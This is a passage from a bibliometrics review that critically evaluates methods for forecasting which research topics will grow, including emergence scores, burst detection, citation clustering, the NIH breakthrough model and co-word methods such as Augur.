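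They also calculated the chance that a term emergent in 2000–2009 would be emergent again in a later ten-year period. It was 36% for 2001–2010 and fell to 18% for 2005–2014. These figures don't reliably measure lasting popularity, because a term can lose its emergent status either when interest fades or when it becomes so common that it fails the novelty test.

Liu and Porter (2020), in *A 3-dimensional Analysis for Evaluating Technology Emergence Indicators*, improved the score and tested it on three fields. They replaced the weak growth test with one that requires a term to grow at least 1.5 times as much as the field's total output. The solar cell field published 9.4 times as many papers in the active period as in the base period, so a term there now needs to appear in 14 times as many papers. They also counted organisations instead of authors, because organisation names are easier to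 match. Finally, they removed terms too common to be informative. Under the old method, the highest-scoring term in the solar cell papers was the name of the field itself.

They then took all the terms that had passed the tests on papers from 2003 to 2012, sorted them by score, and worked out the average number of papers per term in 2010–2012 and 2013–2015. The percentage changes below are calculated from these averages.

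| Field | Score below 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1.77 | Above 1.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear programming | 4.6 → 5.8 (+25%) | 5.5 → 5.5 (0%) | 5.3 → 5.6 (+5%) | 9.0 → 10.3 (+14%) |
| Nano-enabled drug delivery | 7.7 → 10.9 (+43%) | 10.2 → 14.0 (+37%) | 27.1 → 40.8 (+50%) | 43.6 → 58.9 (+35%) |
| Dye-sensitised solar cells | 8.9 → 10.4 (+16%) | 8.5 → 11.6 (+36%) | 10.6 → 14.3 (+34%) | 38.1 → 65.2 (+71%) |

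Liu and Porter conclude that terms scoring above 1.77 appear in more papers and go on to grow rapidly. These terms clearly do appear in more papers, but they grew rapidly only in solar cells, the field in which Carley and colleagues had tested the original score. In drug delivery, they grew the least of the four groups, and in non-linear programming they grew less than terms with a negative score. A high score predicts fairly well that a term will still be among the larger ones three years later. The tests may well do more than the score to separate growing terms from the rest, since every term in the table had already passed them.

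The lists of terms are also unstable. Carley and colleagues warn that small differences in the set of papers, or in how the program merges variant terms, can change which terms qualify, and they advise against relying on individual terms. Liu and Porter applied the old and new methods to the solar cell papers and got 227 and 204 terms, with 174 in common. Their top ten for non-linear programming includes "proposed algorithm" and "consideration", which are not research topics.

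Some of the same researchers then held a competition to find better methods, announced in *Contest* (Porter, Youtie and colleagues, 2018). Entrants received ten years of abstracts and had to predict which topics would be especially active in the next two years. Thirteen teams took part, working on synthetic biology. *Measuring tech emergence* (2020) reports that clustering and merging similar terms helped, as did analysing citations and networks of researchers.

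### Simple methods compared on PubMed

Each test of the emergence score covers a single field, and none counts the flagged terms that later shrank. Gracia avoided both weaknesses by running simple methods on all the topics tracked in PubMed. Gracia used each method, with its original settings, to pick 20 topics for each year from 2017 to 2022, or 120 per method. Under rule (b), a pick succeeded if the topic tripled and reached 100 papers.

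| Method | Succeeded | Shrank | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks (on average) | 1.8 | 10.3 | 107.9 |
| Largest topics in the previous year | 0 | 5 | 115 |
| Growth ratio | 22 | 47 | 51 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 | 65 |

Picking the largest topics is safe but useless for this purpose, because they seldom shrink by 30% and hardly ever triple.

Choosing topics by growth ratio produced 12 times as many successes as choosing at random, but also more than four times as many topics that shrank. A funder who followed the ratio would have backed two shrinking topics for every successful one. There are two likely reasons why it selected so many shrinking topics. First, a sudden event such as the COVID-19 pandemic produces a very high ratio just before interest collapses. Second, if the ratio uses the last full year before the forecast, that year's publication count is both the numerator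 of the ratio and the baseline for judging the outcome. A topic that happened to have a good year therefore looks promising and also has further to fall.

Burst detection did far better, with a precision of 37.5%, 25 times the rate for random picks. Its topics shrank about as often as random picks did. The penalty for changing state probably helps by screening out short spikes. Topic size also matters, because a ranking by burst weight would favour topics already big enough to have a good chance of reaching 100 papers. If every count in the eight-year example were ten times higher, the weight of the burst would rise about tenfold.

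Gracia calls burst detection the best public method but "unusable", because most of its picks neither tripled nor shrank. Gracia has a financial interest in a competing program, and so a reason to make the alternatives look weak. The judgement seems too harsh for a method that was right more than a third of the time when the base rate was 1.4%. The comparison omits recall, so we cannot tell how many successful topics burst detection missed.

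Gracia tried to improve on these results with 262 statistics from the main families of time-series methods, alone and in 1,320 pairs, but none came close to Gracia's own program. Some signals looked promising, such as a topic's spread to new journals or the arrival of new authors. After Gracia controlled for topic size, several measured only size, and some changed direction.

Trying so many methods is risky because the best of several hundred will look good by luck. To measure this effect, Gracia kept each method's picks fixed, shuffled the outcomes at random 20,000 times, and recorded the best score in each round. The picks came from the shortlist of promising topics, on which random picks average 26.7 successes out of 120. The best method in a shuffled round reached as many as 47. A researcher who tested a similar set of methods on such a list and published only the winner could report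 up to 47 successes even if none of the methods had any skill.

### Forecasting the count itself

A forecaster can also predict the number of papers on a topic instead of flagging topics. In *What's next?*, Ofer, Kaufman and Linial (2023) used data from 1979 to 2019 to predict the popularity of 125 topics, mostly in the life sciences, five years ahead. They measured popularity as papers on the topic per 100,000 papers in PubMed. Their inputs included the topic's past popularity and recent changes, its numbers of reviews, research papers and US patents, and the time since it first appeared.

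The main model is a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. An extended version also uses the topic's name, which a language model converts into a list of numbers so that the trees can treat topics with similar names alike. The simplest comparison model is a regression on the topic's popularity five years earlier, which amounts to assuming that its popularity will stay about the same.

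| Model | Average error, papers per 100,000 | Average error, % change | Median error, % change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity five years earlier | 113.8 | 115.4 | 83.4 |
| Linear model with all inputs | 101.2 | 114.8 | 66.2 |
| Decision trees | 75.6 | 60.6 | 18.5 |
| Decision trees with topic names | 58.5 | 48.3 | 15.1 |

The best model roughly halves the average error. The models differ little in the share of variance they explain, because the simple regression already explains 97%. Topics range from a handful of papers to thousands, and large topics stay large, so almost any method can predict their rough size. Percentage change is harder to predict. The simple regression explains only 0.4% of its variance, and the best model explains 45%. The best model's average error is three times its median error, so a few topics that changed dramatically must account for much of the total.

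These errors are very large relative to the size of a new topic. PubMed's main index gained 774,000 papers in 2021, so an average error of 58.5 per 100,000 corresponds to about 450 papers a year. Lu and colleagues use a threshold of 25 papers a year, or about 3 per 100,000. The average error gives some indication of how accurate forecasts are for subjects like ultrasound, but it isn't useful for judging forecasts for a topic that might reach 25 papers.

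On the simpler task of predicting whether a topic would rise or fall, the model was right 88% of the time. Always predicting a rise would have been right 70% of the time, because most of the 125 topics gained popularity. That share is high partly because Ofer and colleagues chose topics that are active today, including some from Wikipedia's page on emerging technologies, and a forecaster in 1995 could not have known which topics those would be. They acknowledge that their selection probably left out topics that had disappeared.

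Ofer and colleagues found that topics with many reviews relative to original research tended to lose popularity later. They suggest that researchers write reviews once a field is mature. During the pandemic, the share of reviews fell because so much new research appeared, so a low share can also be a sign of a temporary surge.

### Patents and information leakage

The abstract of *What's next?* lists "future patents" among the leading indicators, but the model used only past patents, because every input that changes over time came from at least five years before the year to be predicted. The evidence that patents come before papers is weak. Across all topics, popularity correlated only slightly more with patents five years earlier (0.40) than with patents in the same year (0.37). For the gene-editing method CRISPR, papers correlated at 0.98 with patents from the year before, 0.93 with those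 from the same year and 0.88 with those from the year after. This fits the idea that inventors file a patent before they publish. But CRISPR is one topic, and two series that both rise from almost nothing to a high level will be highly correlated at nearly any lag.

Patent offices usually keep applications secret for about 18 months, so a count by filing date would include applications that were not yet public at the forecast date. The preprint of *What's next?* (Ofer and Linial, 2023) describes one patent input as the total "released" each year, which suggests that they counted patents when they became public.

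A more serious risk is that the model may have been trained on outcomes from after the forecast date. Ofer and colleagues trained it on earlier data, tested it on the data that came next, and repeated this in 30 steps. The data has about 4,200 rows, one for each topic and year, so each step covers roughly one year. To fairly test a forecast of popularity in 2015 made from data up to 2010, the model should be trained only on outcomes up to 2010, which leaves a gap of several years. Ofer and colleagues mention no such gap. If they left none, the model was trained on how popular the same topics were in 2011 to 2014, and its advantage over the simple regression is overstated. They do raise a different concern, that the language model learned from texts written up to 2018 and may have picked up which subjects later became important.

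They also published forecasts for 2022 made from 2017 data, and judged most of them correct. The model predicted a decline in influenza research, but this forecast was wrong because of COVID-19. The published list is only a selection from the largest predicted changes, and the training data ran to 2019, so these results are weaker evidence than a full set of forecasts fixed in 2017 would have been.

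### Neural networks

Neural networks can learn from several series at once. Liang and colleagues (2021) applied them to nine features of each topic. In *TrendyGenes*, Serrano Najera, Narganes Carlon and Crowther (2021) treated each human gene as a topic and trained a network on counts from 1980 to 2013, including counts of papers, reviews, clinical trials, drug-company papers and citations. The network then predicted the same counts for 2014 to 2019.

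The predictions were accurate for most genes but much too low for a small group. A forecaster wants to find that small group, so accuracy on the rest is of little help. High accuracy was also easier to achieve because the counts were cumulative. If a gene has 1,000 papers and the network predicts 25 new ones in a year when 50 appear, the forecast for the year is 50% too low, but the forecast for the total is only 2.4% too low.

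Scores for yes-or-no forecasts need the same caution, because their meaning depends on how many topics rise. *The Next Big Thing in Science*, a 2019 talk on predicting topics from two centuries of papers, reports a precision of 74% and a recall of 72% in predicting which topics will become noticeably more frequent over five years than in the ten years before. These give a CSI of 57%. That would be very good if only 5% of topics rose, but if 70% did, as on the list of Ofer and colleagues, flagging every topic would score higher.

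### Topics with almost no history

All these methods need several years of data, and they mostly leave out newer topics. Ofer and colleagues include a topic only once it has had papers in at least four of the previous five years. The emergence score needs three years of use and normally ten years of papers on the surrounding field. Carley and colleagues accept that their score cannot find a term within months of its first use and say a panel of experts might find it sooner.

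A model can learn from older topics and apply what it has learned to a new one. Ofer and colleagues tested this by withholding some topics from training. The average error of the decision trees rose from 75.6 to 134.5 papers per 100,000, which is worse than the 113.8 that the simple regression achieved in the main test. The comparison is rough because the two tests cover different data, but the regression learns nothing specific to individual topics, so it should do about as well on unfamiliar ones. Adding the topic's name raised the error to 198.6, although a name is one of the few things a forecaster knows about a new topic from the start. The withheld topics already had several years of papers, so the test does not cover a topic's first year. The best evidence on that comes from Lu and colleagues. In the first year after a concept entered the thesaurus, their model was barely better than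 flagging every concept.

Counting publications by month instead of by year gives a forecaster more data points sooner. Gracia's program, which uses monthly dates, placed the start of growth for the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in July 2011, 29 months before American regulators approved it. Other ways of calculating the date cut the lead to as little as seven months. Gracia chose sofosbuvir because it is famous, and concedes that such an example proves nothing.

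A larger test by Gracia was less encouraging. Gracia examined whether, among 125 drug molecules, the 109 that survived had shown stronger early signs of growth than the 16 that failed. A randomly chosen survivor had a stronger early signal than a randomly chosen failure 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. With only 16 failures, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. When Gracia compared molecules from the same company, period and type of chemistry, the figure was 41%, so the molecule that would fail tended to have the stronger early signal.

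## Citation patterns as a predictor

Citations record which earlier work researchers used, so they can help distinguish a topic that many groups are building on from one that a few groups are merely writing about. Publication counts do not show this difference. Forecasters use citations both to sort papers into topics and to judge which topics will grow. Both uses are difficult with new papers, which have not yet been cited.

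### Three kinds of citation link

Suppose a subject has five papers. Paper A appeared in 2010 and B in 2011. C (2013) and D (2014) both cite A and B, and E (2016) cites C and D. Bibliometricians link papers in three ways:

- Direct citation links a paper to every paper it cites.
- Co-citation links two papers when a later paper cites both.
- Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same earlier work.

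| Link | Pairs linked | Resulting groups | When C and D join the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | A–C, B–C, A–D, B–D, C–E, D–E | All five papers together | 2014, through A and B |
| Co-citation | A–B, C–D | A with B, C with D, E alone | 2016, when E appears |
| Bibliographic coupling | C–D | C with D, the others alone | 2014, when D appears |

Real programs also weight the links, so that a famous paper is not tied to everything, and then discard the weak ones.

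Bibliographic coupling can link two papers as soon as the second is published, and the link never changes because a published paper's references are fixed. *Citation Indexing* treats this as a shortcoming, since the structure of science changes and co-citation links can change with it. For forecasting, though, an early link is more useful than one that can change. Glänzel and Thijs (2011), in *Using 'core documents' for detecting new emerging topics*, doubt that co-citation suits emerging topics. Co-citation clustering usually starts from highly cited papers, and a topic has none until it reaches a critical mass of papers.

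Coupling has the opposite weakness. It cannot follow a topic for long, because related papers published ten or twenty years apart seldom share many references. Glänzel and Thijs therefore used coupling and shared words to cluster papers from 1999–2003 and 2004–2008 separately, then used direct citations to connect the two sets of clusters. In public health, they found a new cluster of 1,541 papers on the social side of HIV, including stigma. But this method could not detect a topic that began in 2004 until the second window closed at the end of 2008.

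Direct citation connects a new paper to older ones immediately, but it can be slow to separate a new topic from its parent. If C and D had founded a new subject, they would stay grouped with A and B until their successors cited one another more than the older work. Boyack and Klavans nevertheless report in *Accurately identifying topics using text* that direct citation delimits topics in large databases more accurately than the other two links. The four-part score that Klavans and colleagues later used to forecast growth is also based on direct-citation clusters.

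### Recent papers as a sign of growth

If researchers are already citing a topic's newest papers heavily, something has probably just happened in it, and more papers should follow. *Tracking and Predicting Growth Areas in Science* (Small, 2005) tested this idea on three overlapping periods: 1996–2001, 1997–2002 and 1998–2003. For each period, Small took the most cited 1% of papers in each of 22 disciplines, about 20,000 in all, and grouped them by co-citation into roughly 5,000 clusters. Small then linked clusters from successive periods that shared highly cited papers into "strings", and treated each string as one research area over time.

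Small's measure of recency is called currency. For a six-year period it is

currency = 100 × (5 − (last year − average publication year)) / 5

A cluster's currency is 100% if all its highly cited papers come from the last year of the period and 0% if they all come from the first. In 1998–2003, the highly cited papers on webometrics, the statistical study of the web, had an average publication year of 2001, so the cluster's currency was 100 × (5 − 2)/5, or 60%.

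Small then compared each string's currency in one period with its growth in the next.

| Currency | Cases | Average change in number of highly cited papers | Change in citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 616 | +35.4% | +306.8% |
| 60–80% | 1,119 | +18.8% | +89.1% |
| 40–60% | 1,489 | +9.4% | +45.9% |
| 20–40% | 1,511 | +0.3% | +23.3% |
| Up to 20% | 742 | −11.0% | +5.3% |

The averages rose steadily with currency, but individual strings varied so much that the correlation with growth in size was only 0.20, so currency accounts for about 4% of the variation. Average currency was 66% for strings that at least doubled and 46% for strings that lost more than half their papers. The correlation with growth in citations was higher, at 0.43, but Small expected that, because citations usually peak two or three years after publication. Small concluded that currency has limited value as a short-term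 predictor.

Even the weak correlation between currency and size probably overstates what currency can predict. When the period moves forward by a year, papers from its first year drop out of the data. A cluster containing only papers from 1996 has a currency of zero and cannot appear in the 1997–2002 data, however active the subject remains. Old clusters therefore shrink partly because of how Small built the data.

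The table also leaves out clusters that vanished, which are the kind of failure a forecaster most needs to count. A string needs at least two clusters, and the distribution of string sizes implies that about a third of all clusters belonged to no string. Many of these appeared once and left no highly cited paper in the next period.

High currency can also come from events that reveal little about a topic's future. The largest new cluster of 1998–2003 concerned SARS, the respiratory disease that broke out in 2003. It had 25 highly cited papers, all but two of them from that year, so its currency was at least 92%. The score was high because researchers responded quickly to an epidemic, and that response need not last once the epidemic ends. Small also found that about 20 of the 90 largest new clusters formed at least partly because of special issues of journals, in which the authors cite one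 another's papers. Such clusters usually did not change afterwards.

### Nominating topics with two clusterings

Small, Boyack and Klavans tried to find new topics across all of science by requiring two clusterings to agree (*Identifying emerging topics in science and technology*, 2014). Both clusterings used 18 million documents from the Scopus database, published from 1996 to 2010. Their 2013 talk, *Validating emerging topics in science and technology*, explains the steps.

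One clustering used direct citation and produced about 84,000 clusters, most of which lasted all 15 years. New clusters were rare, so the appearance of one was a strong sign of something new. The other used co-citation, clustering each year separately and linking the yearly clusters into threads. Most threads were short and new ones were common, so a new thread alone meant little.

To combine the two, Small and colleagues counted, for each year, how many of each direct-citation cluster's papers belonged to new co-citation threads. They subtracted a second number to penalise clusters that were not new. In their example, 58 of a cluster's 64 papers were in first-year threads, and its "emergence potential" was 58 − 3 = 55. The 3 is presumably the cluster's output in the previous year, since Wang says they measured novelty by earlier output. Like any count of extra papers, the score favours large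 clusters.

They nominated the 25 highest-scoring clusters for each year from 2007 to 2010. Some clusters appeared in several years, so the 100 nominations covered 71 topics. About 40% were in medicine and the life sciences, 34% in engineering and computer science and 26% in the physical sciences. The topics included iron-based superconductors, swine flu, cloud computing and graphene.

Small and colleagues read about each topic to find out what had set it off, and attributed about 60% to a scientific discovery and 40% to a technological innovation. An outside event contributed in 56% of cases, most often a government action, a software release or a new technical standard. On average, a topic first qualified 2.3 years after its most cited paper or the outside event, but the lag varied widely. Iron-based superconductors qualified in 2008, the year of the founding paper, while wireless sensor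 networks qualified in 2006, six years after an American defence agency began to fund them. Agreement between the two clusterings did not exclude every false signal. One of the highest-ranked topics, on the safety of a group of fragrance ingredients, came from a single issue of a journal.

As validation, they looked for major awards to a topic's leading researchers and recognition in the science press, and found many examples, including the 2012 Nobel Prize for reprogramming adult cells. But a prize is weak evidence that a forecast was right. Some of the awards they listed date from 2006, before the first nominations. Others honour work done decades earlier, such as the 2008 Nobel Prize for linking human papillomavirus to cancer. Nobody used a fixed rule to count the nominated topics that failed, or counted the emerging topics that the method missed, so the study reports neither precision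 nor recall.

Small and colleagues later tested their method in reverse, by checking whether it would have found the topics of prize winners. Of 11 winners of the Breakthrough Prize in Life Sciences, a new award that favours recent work, ten worked in clusters with a positive emergence potential and five in clusters that had made a top-25 list. Of 51 winners of the Lasker Award, an older medical prize, 25 worked in clusters with a positive emergence potential and four in clusters that had made a top-25 list. The more important comparison is with a matched group of researchers who worked on the same topics and had similar numbers of citations but no prize. Recent winners did better than this group, but Small and colleagues judged the result neither conclusive nor statistically significant.

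Hindsight also affects the nominations. The direct-citation clusters are based on papers up to 2010, so citations from 2008 to 2010 helped to shape the clusters behind the 2007 list. In the same talk, Small and colleagues proposed another indicator, the "emerge factor", which rises when a topic's young papers gain citations quickly. Its formula includes the following year's citations, so nobody could calculate it in time for a forecast.

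### Published thresholds

Wang thought matching two clusterings was too complex and hard to follow, and used direct citation alone. The method sorted about nine million Web of Science papers from 2003–2012 into roughly 10,000 clusters, then applied four tests. Paper counts are three-year averages, which smooths out chance variation.

- Growth is the yearly number of papers at the end of an interval divided by the number at the start.
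- Novelty requires a small number of papers at the start.
- Impact is the number of citations that papers from the interval received within it.
- Coherence is the number of citations between papers in the cluster, divided by the number of papers.

Wang ran the tests with two-year and five-year intervals. The table gives the thresholds and the values for graphene, with 2005 as the starting year.

| Test | Two-year threshold | Graphene, 2005–2007 | Five-year threshold | Graphene, 2005–2010 |
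|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | at least 2 | 5.2 | at least 5 | 34 |
| Papers a year at the start | at most 100 | 39 | at most 100 | 39 |
| Citations | at least 1,500 | 6,513 | at least 2,500 | 100,340 |
| Coherence | at least 1 | 21.6 | at least 1 | 21.6 |

The two-year thresholds selected 16 topics and the five-year thresholds 15, with 12 in common. Anyone with access to a citation database can rerun these tests with different thresholds to see which topics drop out. For example, graphene would fail if growth had to be at least tenfold in two years. Research on the use of citations to evaluate scientists boomed after the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005, but failed the novelty test because it already had more than 260 papers a year. Wang also found few topics in computer science, probably because the data excluded conference papers.

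Seven of Wang's 19 topics also appear among those that Small and colleagues nominated. Both studies used the same direct-citation clustering method, though on different databases, which makes the agreement less impressive. Small and colleagues had more than eight times as many clusters as Wang, and their list has eight graphene topics where Wang's has one.

Wang argues that nobody can estimate the precision or recall of such a method because no definitive list of emerging topics exists. That is true of detection, where people disagree about what counts as emerging, but a forecast can be scored at its horizon using an outcome rule fixed in advance. Wang's thresholds could be tested as forecasts in this way, but the study did not follow topics after they qualified. Graphene would have been a success, since it could have been flagged at the end of 2007 at the earliest, when it had 415 papers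 a year, and by 2012 it had 3,422. But the clusters and the coherence score both use data up to 2012, so a forecaster in 2007 would have had to rebuild them with less information.

### A pattern that preceded breakthroughs

Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025), at the Office of Portfolio Analysis of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), avoided that problem by rebuilding their clusters for every year. In *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, they looked for signs of a breakthrough in co-citation networks drawn from PubMed. They made one network for each year from 1981 to 2017, leaving later papers out of each one, and followed each cluster from year to year as it grew, split or merged with others.

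The team picked 21 breakthroughs from 1984 to 2014 that had led to major prizes and used a regression model to find what their clusters had in common beforehand. *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* (Townson, 2026) reports that the strongest sign was a high share of papers that had not been in the cluster the year before. Growth, dense links and unusually influential papers also mattered, and clusters that led to breakthroughs had merged with others more often. In *Making Our Own Luck*, Willis, a member of the team, interprets the pattern as scientists moving to a promising new idea and staking their reputations on it. Gracia reports that the pattern appeared on average more than five years before the papers that announced the discovery.

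A sample of breakthroughs alone can show how often breakthroughs had the pattern, but not how often the pattern led to a breakthrough. Measuring that requires a sample that also includes topics that never took off. The team counted about 50,000 topics in PubMed. If all 21 breakthroughs had the pattern and so did 1% of the other topics, a forecaster who relied on it would flag about 520 topics and be right about 4% of the time. Even the share of breakthroughs with the pattern makes the method look better than it is, because the team derived the pattern from the same 21 cases.

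Davis and colleagues partly addressed this by applying the model to all topics in 1994–1997. It flagged only 18, so the pattern is rare. Willis reports that 17 of them led to a breakthrough, which would be a precision of 94%. The exception was a class of painkillers that included Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew after researchers linked it to heart problems. The team found no significant award for one of the 17, a set of questionnaires on the quality of life of people with HIV. Precision was therefore 16 out of 18, or 89%, by the prize standard that defined the original 21.

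The team judged these outcomes afterwards, without a fixed rule, and a topic had many chances to win some award over the two decades, so the figures are less impressive than they look. The awards they accepted range from Nobel Prizes to a surgical college's innovation prize. They would need to know how often equally active topics without the pattern received similar recognition, a comparison that was inconclusive when Small and colleagues made it. Neither Willis nor Townson reports how many of the 18 were among the 21 that shaped the model.

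Recall is unknown too, because the published accounts do not give the number of prize-winning topics the model missed in 1994–1997. With 17 correct flags and one false one, the CSI would be 49% if the model had missed 17 breakthroughs and 10% if it had missed 150. Willis concedes that the model may miss some breakthroughs and that their rarity makes its accuracy hard to estimate formally.

The lead time varies between cases, and in Willis's main example the pattern appeared after the discovery itself. Researchers identified the gene for leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, in 1994 and showed what the hormone did in 1995. The pattern appeared in the data for 1996, 14 years before the 2010 Lasker Award, but specialists already knew by 1996 that leptin was important.

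Forecasting breakthroughs also differs from forecasting popularity. A prize-winning method might need few further papers, while a disappointing class of drugs can generate a large literature on what went wrong. The pattern requires a burst of new papers, so a flagged topic is already growing. The team did not test whether flagged topics went on to attract more papers, or for how long.

NIH says that the tool scans more than 35 million publications for topics likely to yield a breakthrough within two to twelve years, and that a patent is pending. Gracia found no sealed list of these forecasts that would let outsiders judge them later. Willis proposes an experiment in which a funder would identify about 30 flagged topics from 2018–2023, support a random half for ten years at about $300 million a year, and compare the two halves. This would test whether funding helps flagged topics. Testing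 whether the flag predicts anything would also require a group of similar unflagged topics.

Drug approvals provide a more definite outcome than prizes. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* (2026) used citation clusters to predict which topics would produce drugs approved by American regulators. The model predicted 80% of the target drugs, and 65% at least eight years before approval. Its F1 score of 0.84 equals a CSI of 72%, but how good a forecast that is depends on how many of the candidate topics yielded a drug. A large number of reviews was one sign that a topic would produce an approved drug, whereas Ofer and colleagues had found that topics with many reviews relative to original research tended to lose popularity. Both findings can be true, because a drug may reach approval as basic research on the subject matures. An indicator that works for one outcome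 may therefore mislead about another.

### Disruption and unusual combinations

Two well-known measures describe single papers rather than clusters, which the measures so far describe. They might help test whether a topic with many original papers is more likely to stay popular.

The disruption index compares later papers that cite a paper without its references with those that cite both:

disruption = (papers citing only it − papers citing it and its references) / (both of these + papers citing only its references)

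A paper scores close to 1 if researchers cite it instead of the work it built on, and close to −1 if they keep citing both together. In the five-paper example, E cites C but neither A nor B, and D cites A and B but not C. C therefore scores (1 − 0)/(1 + 0 + 1) = 0.5. At the end of 2015, before E appeared, nobody had cited C, so its score was 0.

The other measure, atypicality, compares how often researchers cite a pair of journals together with how often they would if citations were random. A paper that cites a rare pair is atypical. Forecasters can calculate atypicality as soon as a paper is published because it doesn't depend on later citations.

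Gracia averaged both scores over the papers on each topic and tested whether the averages picked out future successes from a shortlist of promising topics. Neither did better than chance. Gracia expected the disruption index to fail at the forecast date, when few later papers existed, but it also failed when recalculated with all the citations known in 2026, so missing data cannot be the whole explanation.

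Gracia's reason is that these scores describe what a single paper contributes, while a forecast concerns a whole topic. When a topic takes off, most of its new papers extend and confirm earlier ones, so they score as consolidating however fast the topic is growing. Averaging makes this worse, because if one highly disruptive paper founds a topic and 199 others follow, the founding paper has only 0.5% of the weight in the average. A test using each topic's highest score or its earliest papers might give a different result.

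Gracia points out that the inventors of these measures never claimed to identify when a topic began, and that the test calculated atypicality more roughly than the original method. Gracia also published no counts, because they could reveal how the commercial program chooses its shortlist. Random picks from that shortlist succeed far more often than random picks from all tracked topics, so the scores may still have some predictive value across PubMed as a whole.

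## Co-word networks and new combinations of terms as a predictor

Citations to a new paper take time to build up, but its words are available on the day it is published. Many new topics begin when researchers combine subjects that others have studied separately. A forecaster can therefore look for terms that have started to appear together in papers, or that appear together more and more often.

### How co-word analysis works

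The sociologist Michel Callon and colleagues introduced co-word analysis in 1983 as a way to map a field from the terms in its papers. The analyst first counts the papers in which each pair of terms appears together. Common terms often appear together by chance, so the next step corrects for how common each one is. A widely used correction is the equivalence index:

e = c² / (a × b)

Here a and b are the numbers of papers that use each term, and c is the number that use both. The index is 1 if the terms always appear together and 0 if they never do. If 100 papers use one term, 25 use another and 20 use both, then e = 20²/(100 × 25) = 0.16. Two general terms with 10,000 and 5,000 papers might share 100 papers, five times as many, but their index would be 0.0002.

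A clustering program then groups strongly linked terms. A cluster's density is the average strength of the links between its terms, and its centrality is the total strength of its links to outside terms. A cluster of three terms with links of 0.16, 0.10 and 0.04 has a density of 0.10. If its only outside links have strengths of 0.03 and 0.02, its centrality is 0.05.

A cluster with high density and low centrality is usually a self-contained speciality. High centrality and low density suggest a subject that many others draw on but few people study for its own sake. If both are low, the cluster may be a new topic that has not yet taken shape or an old one that is declining. A single map cannot show which, so a forecaster needs maps from several years.

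### Rising terms that appear together

Ohniwa, Hibino and Takeyasu applied co-word analysis to PubMed in 2010. They treated a MeSH term as emerging if it was in the top 5% by yearly increase, then grouped emerging terms that appeared in the same papers. The rule is relative, so some terms qualify every year even if none has grown unusually fast.

*Generating process of emerging topics in the life sciences* (Ohniwa and Hibino, 2019) uses about 30 million papers from 1970 to 2017 to examine each emerging term one year before it qualified as emerging. About 75% of the terms had already appeared in a paper with another emerging term, and most of these pairings occurred again in the year the term qualified. Ohniwa and Hibino take this as support for their hypothesis that emerging topics generate new ones.

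The 75% is hard to interpret without the same figure for terms that did not emerge, because such pairings are common by chance. Suppose that 5% of headings are emerging and that each paper carries ten other headings picked at random. About 40% of papers would then include an emerging heading, and a term with only three papers that year would have a 79% chance of appearing with at least one. Real headings are not picked at random, but by this estimate ordinary terms could easily reach 75%.

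### Forecasting a topic that has no name

Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2018), in *AUGUR*, tried to forecast topics before they have a name or papers of their own. In an earlier study of three million computer science papers, they had compared the parts of a topic network where a new subject was about to appear with the parts around established subjects. Existing topics near the future newcomers had been appearing together at an increasing rate. Their method, Augur, searches for this acceleration in six steps:

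1. Build a network of topics for each of five consecutive years. The topics come from the Computer Science Ontology, a structured list that merges variants such as "semantic web" and "semantic web technologies".
2. Calculate the strength of each link in each year. Augur divides the number of joint papers by each topic's total and takes the harmonic mean of the two results, which simplifies to 2c / (a + b). The pair with 100, 25 and 20 papers has a strength of 0.32.
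3. Fit a straight line through the five yearly strengths. Its slope is the "pace of collaboration". If two topics with 100 papers a year share 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 papers in successive years, the pace is 0.017 a year.
4. Find every triangle of three linked topics, take the harmonic mean of its three slopes, and discard the slow triangles. Filtering whole triangles instead of single links can keep a weak link if the other two are strong.
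5. Look for local peaks, meaning triangles with a faster pace than any neighbour that shares two of their topics. Expand each peak into a cluster by adding its neighbours and their neighbours.
6. Keep the 15 fastest links in each cluster, then merge clusters that are more than 70% alike.

The result is a list of existing topics, called ancestors, from which a new topic should soon emerge. One cluster from 1998–2002 included "query languages", "metadata", "information retrieval" and "search engines". Salatino and colleagues matched it with semantic search, which appeared in 2003. Augur also lists authors and papers that span the cluster, but a person still has to work out what the new topic might be.

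For the test, Salatino and colleagues collected 1,408 topics that debuted between 2000 and 2011. They counted a topic's debut as the first year it reached at least five papers, not the first year its name appeared, because the name may have meant something else earlier. "Linked data", for example, was a database term before it became a way of publishing data on the web. As each new topic's ancestors, they took the 25 topics it shared the most papers with in its first five years.

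They then compared each year's clusters with the ancestors of topics that debuted in the following two years. A cluster matched a topic if at least 10% of the entries on either list were on both. Precision was the share of clusters that matched a new topic, and recall was the share of new topics that matched a cluster. The table also gives results for a stricter 20% threshold.

| Last year of data | Debuts in next two years | Precision, 10% overlap | Recall, 10% overlap | Precision, 20% overlap | Recall, 20% overlap |
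|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 343 | 86% | 76% | 64% | 41% |
| 2002 | 353 | 82% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 2005 | 194 | 71% | 66% | 56% | 43% |
| 2006 | 87 | 43% | 51% | 30% | 28% |
| 2009 | 17 | 9% | 76% | 3% | 24% |

Salatino and colleagues attribute the later decline to missing data, which left few new topics for the clusters to match, and they do not trust the results after 2006. By the same reasoning, the early results look less impressive, because each cluster from 1999 could match any of 343 new topics.

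The threshold for a match is also low, since a cluster of 20 topics needs only five in common with a list of 25 to exceed 10%. Salatino and colleagues then added broader subject areas to both lists, which makes overlap more likely. Without these additions, precision for 1999 was 68% and recall 49%. One cluster could match many topics. Of the 103 clusters Augur found in the data for 2000, about 80 matched about 290 new topics, or more than three each on average.

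Augur did much better than four standard clustering algorithms, the best of which had a precision of 27% and a recall of 11% in 1999. But these algorithms handled the dense network badly, and three of them put more than 1,000 topics into a single cluster. Comparing Augur's clusters with random groups of active topics of the same size would have been more useful, because it would show how many matches happen by chance. The ontology also introduces some hindsight, since its makers built it from a later collection of 16 million papers, and the list of new topics includes only topics in the ontology.

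A topic counts as a success for Augur if it reaches five papers, far fewer than the 25 in a year that Lu and colleagues required. A topic that reached five papers in 2003 and then disappeared would still count, so even a perfect score would not show that Augur can predict sustained popularity.

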